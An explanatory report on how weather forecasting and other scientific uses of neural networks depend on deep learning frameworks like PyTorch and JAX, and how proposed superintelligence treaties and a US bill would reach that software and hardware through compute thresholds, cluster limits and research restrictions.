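# How scientific computing and narrow AI depend on general deep learning frameworks, and what restricting them would cost

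## What deep learning frameworks do and who maintains them

A deep learning framework is a software library for building, training and running neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. The two most relevant to this report are PyTorch, which Meta released in 2016 and handed to a non-profit foundation in 2022, and JAX, which Google develops. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, use these libraries to train their models. Meteorologists use the same libraries to forecast the weather, biologists to predict the shapes of proteins, physicists to simulate materials, and software makers to build tools that read medical scans. Frontier developers and these specialized users also rely on much the same chips.

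Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task, usually aim to spare scientific computing and narrow AI. But a rule on the shared software or chips would affect everyone who uses them. How much it would affect each kind of user depends on which parts of the software they need and who pays to maintain those parts.

### The layers, from arrays of numbers to the chip

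The basic object in any framework is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A series of temperatures is a one-dimensional tensor, and a greyscale X-ray is a two-dimensional one. A global weather map on a quarter-degree grid has 721 by 1,440 numbers for each variable, and including several variables and altitudes adds dimensions. A network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are also tensors.

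Besides array arithmetic, frameworks provide automatic differentiation, which computes exactly how much a program's output changes as each of its inputs or parameters changes. Training depends on these derivatives to determine which way to adjust each parameter to improve the model. PyTorch computes them in a module named autograd. JAX's grad function takes a program and returns a second program that computes the first one's derivatives.

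PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the Python code reaches it. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (Ba Alawi, 2025) contrasts this with early versions of TensorFlow, Google's older framework, in which users had to define the whole graph of operations before anything ran. Immediate execution makes errors easy to find but loses some speed, because neighbouring operations can't be merged. A compiler recovers that speed by rewriting a long stretch of operations as fewer, faster ones. PyTorch's compiler is optional, whereas JAX passes its computations to a compiler named XLA.

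The layer below the compiler consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on one type of chip. NVIDIA supplies its kernels in libraries built on its CUDA programming platform, and AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm. Good kernels take skilled people a long time to write. In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) took in Helion, a kernel-writing language from Meta that automatically searches hundreds of candidate versions of a kernel. A few months later, in the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, the Helion team claimed that a single Helion kernel for attention, the central operation of language models, had beaten specialist kernels on both an NVIDIA chip and a Google one. If that held for other operations, moving scientific code between chips would take less work. But the developers were assessing their own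 project, and language-model companies have more reason to spend effort on attention than on any other operation.

When one chip is too small or too slow for a model, the work has to be spread over several chips, which must continually exchange results. Communication software splits up the data or the model and adds together the derivatives that each chip has computed. The bottom layer is the chip itself, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or AMD, or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips perform thousands of small calculations in parallel. An ordinary processor can run the same code, but much more slowly.

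### One training step by hand

Suppose the model y = a·x + b, with parameters a and b, is being fitted to two observations, y = 3 at x = 1 and y = 5 at x = 2. The starting guess is a = 1 and b = 0.

The forward pass runs the model, which predicts 1 and 2, so the errors are −2 and −3. Averaging their squares gives the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is. Here the loss is (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5.

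The backward pass works from the loss towards the parameters, using the chain rule to multiply simple derivatives. The derivative of a squared error is twice the error, which gives −4 for the first observation and −6 for the second. Each error changes one for one with b, so the derivative for b is the average of −4 and −6, or −5. Each error changes x times as fast with a, so the derivative for a is the average of −4 × 1 and −6 × 2, or −8. Both derivatives are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss.

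The update subtracts a small fraction of each parameter's derivative from that parameter, here 0.1 of it, which gives a = 1.8 and b = 0.5. The new predictions are 2.3 and 4.1, and the loss drops from 6.5 to 0.65. More steps would bring the model close to the exact answer, a = 2 and b = 1.

In Ba Alawi's sample code, the PyTorch version of this loop takes only a few lines, with one command for the backward pass and another for the update. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all parameters and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, whether the model has two parameters or two billion. Estimating the derivatives by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the model would take two billion runs for the larger model.

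Training repeats all three steps. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only the first. For example, with a fixed at 1.8 and b at 0.5, an x of 3 gives 5.9. Because it skips the other two steps, inference takes less memory than training. It can also run outside the original framework, since PyTorch can export a model to ONNX, an exchange format that other software can run.

### The same derivatives without a neural network

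Automatic differentiation does not require a neural network. Suppose a cup of tea cools from 80 °C to 68.6 °C in two minutes in a room at 20 °C. By Newton's law of cooling, the tea cools at a rate equal to the difference between its temperature and the room's, multiplied by a constant k that depends on the cup. The task is to find k.

With a guess of k = 0.2 per minute and steps of one minute, the simulated tea cools by 0.2 × 60 = 12 degrees in the first minute, to 68 °C. In the second it cools by 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 degrees, to 58.4 °C. This is 10.2 degrees too cold, a squared error of 104.04.

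To correct k, a framework differentiates through the simulation. Raising k lowers the first temperature at a rate of 60 degrees per unit of k, and the second at a rate of 60 + 48 − 0.2 × 60 = 96. The last term is subtracted because tea that has already cooled further has less heat left to lose. The derivative of the squared error is then 2 × (−10.2) × (−96) = 1,958.4. With a step size of 0.00005, k moves from 0.2 to about 0.102, and the simulation ends at 68.4 °C, within a quarter of a degree of the measurement.

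The model here is a law of physics, and k is a property of the cup. The same procedure works for a fluid or a crystal with thousands of unknown coefficients, although such work often needs higher numerical precision than AI training does. Because this work involves no learned model, a restriction on neural networks would not affect it, but a restriction on the frameworks would.

### What every user needs and what large runs need

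| Layer | Examples | Running a finished model | Training on one chip | Training on a large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensors | PyTorch tensors, JAX arrays | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Automatic differentiation | autograd, grad | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, XLA | Optional in PyTorch | Optional in PyTorch | Optional, but saves much time |
| Kernel library | CUDA libraries, ROCm | Needed | Needed | Needed |
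| Communication | PyTorch's distributed module, DeepSpeed | Only for very large models | Not needed | Needed |

Only the communication software is used mainly for large training runs, but a scientific model trained on a few dozen chips uses the same module as a frontier model trained on tens of thousands. Cluster features also ship with the rest of the framework. According to the PyTorch Foundation's mid-2026 update, PyTorch 2.13 included both new communication methods for large clusters and much faster attention on Apple's chips. A lawmaker who wanted to halt work only on cluster features would have to split a single package.

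Many scientists need more than inference. In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify natural-science papers from four large open-access publishers. Of 4,656 papers that used deep learning, 1,833 reused a pre-trained model, and 1,329 of those adapted it to a different task. Adapting a model usually means training it further, which takes automatic differentiation. The researchers found the papers by searching for terms such as "deep learning", so the counts don't show how common reuse is in science as a whole. They also checked only 20 of the classifier's responses by hand, but moderate classification errors would not change the finding that adaptation is the most common kind of reuse, because its lead is so large.

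Maintenance is also uneven. PyTorch's list of maintainers (2026) shows nine active maintainers for the distributed module and one for linear algebra. It shows only emeritus maintainers for Fourier transforms and sparse matrices, which are both widely used in physics and engineering code. Other maintainers can still fix bugs there, but the staffing suggests that PyTorch's sponsors give these modules lower priority.

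### Which frameworks developers and researchers use

Frontier developers have made fewer first-hand statements about using PyTorch than its reputation would suggest. Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, gave the broadest figure in Tech.eu's *Pytorch* (2026), saying that more than 90 per cent of the laboratories developing frontier models use PyTorch. He has an interest in a high figure, and the article does not list the laboratories. "Use" could also mean anything from a whole training system to a few experiments. OpenAI publicly committed to standardising on PyTorch, but the announcement, which Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning* discussed, dates from 2020. Google is the clearest exception, since its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists JAX and Pathways, an in-house system, as the training software.

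The PyTorch Foundation also hosts Ray, a program for spreading work over many machines. The foundation's mid-2026 update lists MAI-Thinking-1, Composer 2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the frontier models that developers built with Ray.

The most quoted figure for PyTorch's share of research papers is about 80 per cent. Ba Alawi traces it to the website Papers with Code, which in 2023 counted the papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that named a framework. At the end of 2024, the PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Grows as the Dominant Open Source Framework for AI and ML* cited a Linux Foundation report that put PyTorch's adoption in model training at 63 per cent. A 2025 Meta post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, claims 70 per cent of AI research implementations but links to no source. These figures have different denominators, so they cannot show whether PyTorch's share has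 fallen. None covers the natural sciences separately, so the share of weather or protein papers that use PyTorch or JAX has to be worked out from individual systems.

### Who writes and pays for PyTorch, JAX and CUDA

Meta's employees made most of the changes to PyTorch's code in the periods studied, although the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* statistics page credits the project with 39,981 contributors from 5,666 organisations. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, examined every contribution from April 2020 to September 2023 and found that Meta's employees were 34 per cent of the contributors but made over 70 per cent of the commits (individual sets of code changes). Staff at 72 other prominent firms, including NVIDIA, Apple and Microsoft, made about 7 per cent. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source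 Software Projects*, found that up to September 2022 Meta's share in PyTorch and Google's share in TensorFlow were each roughly 80 per cent. Meta's share may well be smaller today, since these counts end three years ago.

In September 2022 Meta gave the project to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. As *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence (2024)* describes the arrangement, the foundation pays for hosting and events and holds assets such as the website, while the project keeps its own technical leadership. Yue and Nagle used the handover as a natural experiment. Participation by outside firms rose by about a quarter, and Meta's, after a brief increase, fell sharply. Chip makers accounted for the outside growth, while cloud providers and application developers carried on as before. The authors' explanation is that a chip maker depends on PyTorch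 running well on its hardware and had been wary of investing in software that a single company controlled. (Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the paper states that the funder had no role in it.)

Companies pay for influence over the PyTorch Foundation. Platinum members pay $350,000 a year and each get a seat on the governing board, while Gold members pay $150,000, according to the foundation's membership page. Universities join free, as Carnegie Mellon, Monash and Leicester did in February 2026, but have no board vote. The newest Platinum members include two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon (Lagonsin, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon join PyTorch Foundation board*), and the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius, whose membership the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced on October 20.

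Membership fees cover only part of the cost of maintaining PyTorch. Before a change is accepted, servers rebuild the library and test it on many kinds of chip. In the January review by the PyTorch Foundation (2026), Luca Antiga, who chairs its technical council, said this testing costs more than $1.5 million a month, or $18 million a year, and that Meta and Amazon's cloud business pay the most, followed by NVIDIA and AMD. In February the PyTorch Foundation (2026) reported 33 member organisations. Even if all of them had paid the Platinum rate, their fees would have totalled about $11.6 million, much less than a year of testing costs. According to the same post, the testing would not be sustainable without the support of members and partners.

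JAX has no comparable foundation. Google pays most of JAX's developers and publishes the code under an open licence. Judging by TensorFlow, another Google project, the company's staff probably also write most of the code. NVIDIA owns CUDA outright and funds it from chip sales.

Scientists therefore get their software free because Meta, Google, Amazon, NVIDIA and AMD have commercial reasons to maintain it, and a prohibition would constrain several of these firms. Some of those reasons would remain. A chip maker that could still sell to hospitals and weather services would still want PyTorch to run on its products, though a smaller market would support fewer engineers. Meta's motive under a prohibition is harder to predict. PyTorch's licence would let universities or governments copy the code and maintain it themselves, if they could find the engineers and the $18 million a year for testing.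 They could not do this with most of CUDA, because NVIDIA keeps that source code closed.

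## How current prohibition proposals would reach frameworks and chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, and has drafted two versions of a treaty to prohibit its development. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency under a fifteen-member council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would instead give the leading role to the United States and China. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress with the same aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

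Neither MIRI version names PyTorch, JAX, CUDA or any other framework or kernel library in its definitions or in its articles on training, chips and research. The summaries that the bill's sponsors have published don't name any either. A restriction on the software would have to come from clauses about something else, and some of those clauses are broad enough to cover it.

### Limits on the size of a training run

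MIRI measures a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it uses. The web draft would not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. It would require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency before starting them, and would ban larger runs. Post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

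A report would have to include all the training code and the estimated FLOP, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period repeatedly. It could also order a pause during a run.

These numbers were chosen to fit the proposal's second limit, on clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. An NVIDIA H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers (FP8), so 16 of them have a top speed of about 3.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in FP8. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data, so the calculation uses half that speed, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, 16 chips would take about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10²² FLOP. They would take 73 days to reach the post-training ceiling and two years to reach the threshold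 above which runs are banned. In FP16 all these times double.

A laboratory with 16 chips could reach the reporting threshold in a week or two, but it could hardly reach the FLOP cap at which the ban begins. A national research centre with 1,000 H100s could reach that cap in 12 days, so for large scientific users the cap would matter more than the size of their machines.

The definitions also cover work that has little to do with frontier AI. The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, including a large search over many versions of a model. If a laboratory trained 200 candidate versions of a rainfall model at 10²⁰ FLOP each, which would take 16 H100s less than two hours per version, the search would total 2 × 10²² FLOP and would apparently have to be reported. It is less clear whether fitting the coefficients of a physical simulation, like the cooling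 constant of a cup of tea, counts as training an AI. The draft's definition of AI covers any system that can learn from experience and improve. The draft calls this definition "possibly too broad" and suggests that a later version leave out spellcheckers and image recognition. That change would matter to hospitals, because software that outlines tumours on scans is a form of image recognition.

The post-training ceiling would cover every older model, including small scientific ones. The stated reason for it is that 50 to 100 models, many of them free to download, had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. But a weather service would also be affected. It could train a new model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP after reporting it, but could not spend the same amount on improving the model it already had.

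Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Only the Executive Council could grant exemptions, by a two-thirds vote (ten of its fifteen members). It could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or presume approval for smaller ones. The exemption clause mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but weather forecasting and materials science would have to qualify as "other activities", and six members could block an exemption for them.

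### Which computers the cluster limit covers

The cluster limit is measured in H100-equivalents, so it applies to any make of chip. NVIDIA's older A100 performs 312 trillion FP16 operations per second, and 51 of them would exceed the limit. Chips in the same building count together. One of the draft's examples is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". Three university departments that each owned one such server would seem to fit this example even if they never connected the servers.

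The list of examples ends with "every supercomputer". Read literally, this includes machines made of ordinary processors, which run conventional weather and climate simulations without neural networks. An explanatory note requires monitoring only where the chips could be configured to train or run AI, but ordinary processors can run PyTorch, so the note would exempt few machines.

Owners would have 120 days to bring a covered cluster into a declared facility. After that, governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move to a larger site, where their owners would use them remotely. The proposal describes this as no great burden because cloud computing already works that way. That is a fair assessment for a research group that already rents its chips, but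 less so for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises. The draft also calls on governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computer hardware, though the proposal says this separation is not strictly necessary. Many supercomputers combine the two in one machine.

Inspectors would then continuously monitor what the chips were doing, and the agency could limit the chips themselves. For example, it could slow the connections between them. This would stop large training runs but still let people use finished models, because training with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than inference does. It would also slow a physics simulation that spans hundreds of chips, since its parts must constantly exchange results. The agency could also restrict numerical precision to distinguish AI from other work. Depending on the rule, this could cut off either the low-precision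 arithmetic that neural networks use or the high-precision arithmetic that simulations use.

If the agency decided it could not verify a cluster's use, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The authors expect that, until monitoring technology matures, most verification will need either permanent on-site inspection or a shutdown. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which they take as a model, monitors about 700 declared nuclear facilities. Universities, companies and public services with more than 16 H100-equivalents may well outnumber those. The draft lets the agency decide whether to apply lighter checks where AI use is unlikely, and a weather service's supercomputer would be an obvious candidate.

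### Restricted research and "controlled tools"

The clauses on training and chips do not restrict the software. Article VIII, on research, comes closer to doing so. In the web draft, it restricts improving the "methods used to create frontier models" if this would make models more capable or AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The definition of these methods lists optimizers (the rules for updating parameters) and parallelism strategies (ways of dividing a training run among many chips). Article VIII separately restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware.

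Framework developers do the kinds of research the definition describes. PyTorch 2.13 added communication methods, which are parallelism strategies, and faster attention on Apple's chips, which serves consumer hardware. On a plain reading, the agency could treat both as restricted research. The definition excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, so a speed-up used only for inference might be exempt, but most kernels are also used for training.

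The agency would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. If the agency banned performance work on frameworks, scientists could keep the releases they had, but nobody could publish faster ones.

Article VIII also forbids governments to assist banned research, and its examples of assistance include teaching, publishing and "providing controlled tools or chips". The treaty's definitions do not explain what a controlled tool is. If the agency decided that PyTorch was one, its maintainers could still supply weather services, but not anyone doing banned research. PyTorch is a free download that needs no account, so the maintainers do not know who uses it. To be sure of complying, they would have to check each user's identity and purpose, which would amount to licensing. As a precedent for controlling techniques that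 people mostly use as software, MIRI's annotations cite US arms-trafficking rules, which classed cryptography as a defence article until 1996.

Scher and colleagues defend the research restrictions by arguing that halting some research allows small clusters to stay free of monitoring. On past trends, better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, and to less than one chip after three, to give the same protection. Monitoring would then reach small laboratories and eventually home computers.

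The argument is strong for new model designs and optimizers, which reduce the FLOP that training needs, but much weaker for kernels and compilers, which mostly bring a chip closer to its top speed. A cluster running at half its top speed, as in MIRI's calculation, can gain at most a factor of two in total from kernel and compiler work. An agency could therefore exempt most of that work with little loss of safety, though the web draft's reference to efficiency does not distinguish the two kinds of gain.

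### Where the November 2025 paper differs

| Provision | Web draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; no reply in 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training methods above 10²² FLOP | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
| Cluster limit | Computing speed of 16 H100s | Computing speed or memory of 16 H100s |
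| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of fifteen members | Decision of a technical body, which the US or China can veto |
| Research on specific applications | No general exemption | Permitted and encouraged |
| Chip production | Monitored | Monitored, with a possible annual cap |

The paper would restrict scientific research less than the web draft would. It would restrict improvements in training general-purpose systems only if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required. Ordinary framework maintenance would rarely do either. The paper also lists fields in which research may continue, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

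But it is stricter about training runs. The freedom to do climate research does not lift the FLOP thresholds, so a European weather centre that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and either could refuse. Its code could use only methods on the approved list. If its researchers invented a new kind of network layer for data on a sphere, the technical body would have to add that layer to the list before they could use it. This would not affect small models, and an exemption for weather forecasting could create a presumption of approval. Without such an exemption, the groups that try new methods at a large scale would face delays.

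The paper's memory limit also covers more machines. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. The web draft would not cover two eight-chip H200 servers, because its limit applies only above 16 H100-equivalents. But the servers have 2,256 GB of memory in total, which exceeds the paper's limit of 1,280 GB, so under the paper the owner would have to declare them.

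Both versions restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them, with no exception for scientific use. Weather services and laboratories could replace worn-out chips, but they could no longer expect faster ones every few years. The authors call their numbers best guesses, and the treaty's technical staff could change the thresholds. No government has adopted either version.

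### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a review process. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, under which the system must exceed human performance across most domains. Both documents also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. A model that predicts rainfall or protein shapes better than any person does so in only one domain,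 so the permanent ban would not reach it under either definition.

The pause is harder to assess. Neither document contains a compute threshold, an exemption for narrow systems or an explanation of what makes AI "advanced", so its reach depends on the definitions in the bill. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would allow training runs ten times as large as MIRI's cap does. A test based on capabilities could restrict science more. Casar has said that the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons, and on that ground it could cover even a small model that designs proteins or predicts toxicity and took little computation to train.

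After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). People who broke the rules or tried to evade them could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill's sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Because the penalties are heavy and the definition is vague, lawyers at Meta and Google might well advise against publishing new training software, even if the law never mentioned it. If a court dissolved one of these companies, PyTorch or JAX would lose its main contributor.

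The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Associated Press gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, its sponsors told reporters that it should be a priority if Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Even then, they would have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. President Trump, who could veto it, told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, though he seemed to be using the word to mean AI in general. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, for which MIRI's treaty is one model.

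### Four forms of restriction

The four forms of restriction below differ in what happens to someone who uses a framework for science. Neither MIRI nor the bill's sponsors classify restrictions this way. The names are not legal terms, and one law could combine several forms.

| Form | Rule | How it could follow from the current texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Nobody may distribute or use the frameworks | An agency lists frameworks as controlled tools and treats any supply of them as help for banned research |
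| Version freeze | Existing releases stay usable, but nobody may develop them further | An agency bans research on optimizers, parallelism and efficiency, and includes framework development in it |
| Licensed use | Only approved bodies may use the frameworks, for approved purposes | An agency lists frameworks as controlled tools and requires suppliers to check their users |
| Training and chip limits | The software stays free, but large runs and clusters face caps or monitoring | Articles IV, V and VII of MIRI's draft already require this |

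Either MIRI version would certainly limit training and chips, while the other three forms of restriction depend on how an agency interprets the article on research. The web draft could realistically lead to a version freeze, at least for the parts of a framework that serve large clusters. The paper's narrower wording makes a freeze less likely. A strict freeze would also stop bug fixes and support for new chips, while a lenient one would let maintainers continue with both.

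Regulators who want to know who is training models could plausibly require licences for use. This requirement would be easiest to enforce in data centres, where inspectors would already be checking what the chips did, and hardest on laptops.

A full ban on frameworks would require the widest reading of the treaty, and MIRI's own reasoning counts against it. MIRI accepts that governments cannot stop people from using AI models that anyone could download before the treaty, so its proposal limits further training instead. Governments would have the same problem with PyTorch, because millions of copies already exist. A ban on publishing code would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. The If Anyone Builds It annotations note that the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled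 on whether such secrecy rules violate free speech. A full ban is still useful to examine because it sets an upper limit on what permitted research could lose.

Scher and colleagues hope that their research restriction will cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", although it may have to be fairly broad within AI. Their claim covers only the article restricting research, not the effect of the chip rules on supercomputers. It is also unclear whether a neural network for weather forecasting falls inside or outside the line, because the drafts' definition counts it as AI but the paper also describes application-specific work as something to encourage. For the damage to be negligible, both scientists who use the frameworks or chips without neural networks and people who build narrow AI would have to be able to continue their work on frozen or licensed software and monitored chips,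 with little added expense or difficulty.

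## Weather forecasting and ECMWF's AI Forecasting System

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body with 23 member states, runs two global forecasting systems. The older Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the laws of physics and does not need a deep learning framework. The newer Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network written in PyTorch. AIFS became an official ECMWF product on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is, followed on 1 July. Both systems start from the same estimate of the current weather, so comparing them gives a fairly direct measure of what a weather service gains from a framework.

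### From past weather to a forecast

AIFS learns mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a 2016 version of IFS over old observations to fill in the places and heights without measurements. As Lang, Alexe and colleagues describe in *AIFS* (2024), each state of the atmosphere covers 542,080 grid points about 31 km apart. A quarter-degree latitude-longitude grid has roughly twice as many because it crowds points together near the poles. The data for each point include surface values and, at 13 pressure levels, the temperature, humidity, wind in three directions and height of the level.

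AIFS takes two of these states, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the later one. The first part of the network, the encoder, condenses the fine grid onto a coarse one of 40,320 points. The next part uses attention, which compares points in pairs, and on the fine grid this would take too much computation, about 290 billion comparisons per layer if every point were compared with every other. The encoder treats the two grids as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and each coarse point gathers information from the fine points within a certain distance.

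The processor, a 16-layer transformer, then works on the coarse grid. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, but this one processes grid points instead of pieces of text. In each layer, a point exchanges information only with a window of neighbours, so information spreads further with every layer. The decoder returns the result to the fine grid, where each point uses its three nearest coarse points.

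To forecast further ahead, AIFS uses its own prediction as the next input, much as a language model continues a text from the words it has already written. Repeating this sixty times gives a 15-day forecast, which ECMWF produces four times a day.

AIFS is trained in two phases. In the first, it is trained to make six-hour forecasts on ERA5 for 260,000 steps. In the second, it is trained on chains of up to twelve forecasts, covering up to 72 hours, and autograd computes derivatives through the whole chain. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) ran the second phase entirely on ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of current weather that IFS forecasts start from. This fine-tuning matters because AIFS starts its real forecasts from the same analyses.

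ECMWF and several national weather services wrote Anemoi, a toolkit that connects these steps. Anemoi runs on PyTorch, as does PyTorch Geometric, an extension for neural networks that work on graphs.

| Step | PyTorch | PyTorch Geometric | Anemoi | Shared with language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Little | Nothing | Training-ready datasets | Little |
| Encoder and decoder | Tensors, kernels | Graph layers | Model code, links between grids | Attention |
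| Processor | Tensors, attention kernels | Nothing | Model code | Almost everything |
| Training | Automatic differentiation, optimizer, communication | Graph layers | Training schedule, record of experiments | Optimizer, mixed precision, splitting of the model |
| Daily forecast | Tensors, kernels | Graph layers | Input, output and scheduling | Repeated prediction from its own output |

The most computationally demanding steps share the most with language models. One copy of AIFS needs more memory than a single A100 chip has, so Lang and colleagues split each copy over four chips, partly using a pattern for exchanging data between chips that Microsoft's DeepSpeed team developed to train language models on long texts. MIRI's web draft would allow a ban on research into parallelism strategies, which would also cut off a source of improvements for weather models.

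### How much computation the training takes

Lang and colleagues trained the 2024 version on 64 A100 chips in about a week. Each chip can perform at most 312 trillion FP16 operations per second, so 64 of them running for a week (604,800 seconds) would perform at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The true figure is lower, partly because the chips do some of the work in slower FP32 arithmetic. At half the top speed, the speed used in MIRI's own calculation, the run would have used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

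The version that Moldovan and colleagues describe took about three days to train. They trained on 16 examples at a time with four chips for each, which implies 64 chips again and an upper bound of 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about half of MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² and less than a hundredth of its ban threshold of 10²⁴. If each forecast in a chain takes as much compute as one pre-training step, fine-tuning accounts for about a sixth of the total, or at most 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

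Other parts of ECMWF's work would come closer to the reporting threshold:

- Ensemble training costs more, as Moldovan and colleagues note. If it took four times the computation, its upper bound would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP.
- If the agency counted several trial versions as one search, two full trainings at top speed, or four at half speed, would together pass 10²².
- IFS uses a grid of about 0.1 degrees, with twelve times as many points as AIFS. If cost grows in proportion, training AIFS on that grid would take up to 6 × 10²² FLOP, and hourly instead of six-hourly steps would raise this to about 4 × 10²³.

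All of these would be reportable, but none would be large enough to be banned. The cluster limit would apply sooner. Sixty-four A100s equal about 20 H100s, above the limit of 16. In 2025 ECMWF added a cluster of 120 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation. The Italian supercomputer Leonardo, on which Moldovan and colleagues trained their version, is many times larger.

### Forecast skill compared with IFS

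Lang and colleagues compared the two systems over 2022, a year not in AIFS's training data, with forecasts starting twice a day. They checked the results against ECMWF's analyses and against measurements from weather balloons and ground stations. From the second day onwards, AIFS's errors were typically around 10 per cent lower than those of IFS throughout the troposphere, the layer that contains most weather. IFS was more accurate at an altitude of about 20 km, which was given little weight in AIFS's training. AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than IFS but underestimated their strength.

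For the 2025 version, Moldovan and colleagues repeated the test on 2023 data. In the northern hemisphere, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of IFS in the medium range, so its six-day forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days. In a presentation, ECMWF (2026) equated the gain over physics-based models to about ten years of research and development. AIFS's developers produced both evaluations, though the balloon and station measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on either model.

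AIFS improves least on some of the weather that matters most. The standard training method penalises squared errors, so it penalises a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the storm should have been and once where it should not, and a blurred storm scores better. AIFS was about a day ahead of IFS on rainfall overall, but it predicted too few days with more than 10 mm, and IFS scored better on those. Moldovan and colleagues show that AIFS can still forecast an extreme event. It forecast a record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than IFS, though they chose the case themselves.

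*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reached the opposite result for wind speed at 10 metres. It compared 50-member ensembles from IFS and the first version of the AIFS ensemble. Before any statistical correction, the IFS ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length. Wind farm operators and the forecasters who issue storm warnings depend on this variable, so a general claim that AI forecasts are better would mislead them.

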